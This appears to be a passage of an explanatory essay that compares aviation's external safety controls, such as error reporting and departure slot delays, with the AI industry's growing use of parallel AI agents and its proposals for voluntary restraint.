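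The FAA's standard error reports let researchers study controllers' routine mistakes in bulk. But outsiders learn about agents' errors in everyday work largely from what companies choose to publish. For example, Naam used little or no data from Anthropic because the company had not released as much detail as OpenAI.

Aviation can also delay flights before takeoff, as Europe's flow unit does with departure slots. Demand for AI agents, meanwhile, has grown quickly. iXBT reports that by mid-October 2026, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16. The median researcher's daily use rose by 62 per cent in a month, to $2,400 at list prices.

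Recent proposals for restraint in the AI industry concern safety standards and the pace of development. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist that companies share a measure of how well their models predict text, to help them agree on both. Leading companies had already promised, in a voluntary accord with the White House, to work on common standards. Such agreements could slow the arrival of more capable models, but they wouldn't stop anyone from starting a seventeenth agent. An employer could limit the number of agents itself, as Reid and colleagues recommend, but it also wants the work finished. In aviation, the flow unit that delays a flight is separate from the airline that wants it to leave.
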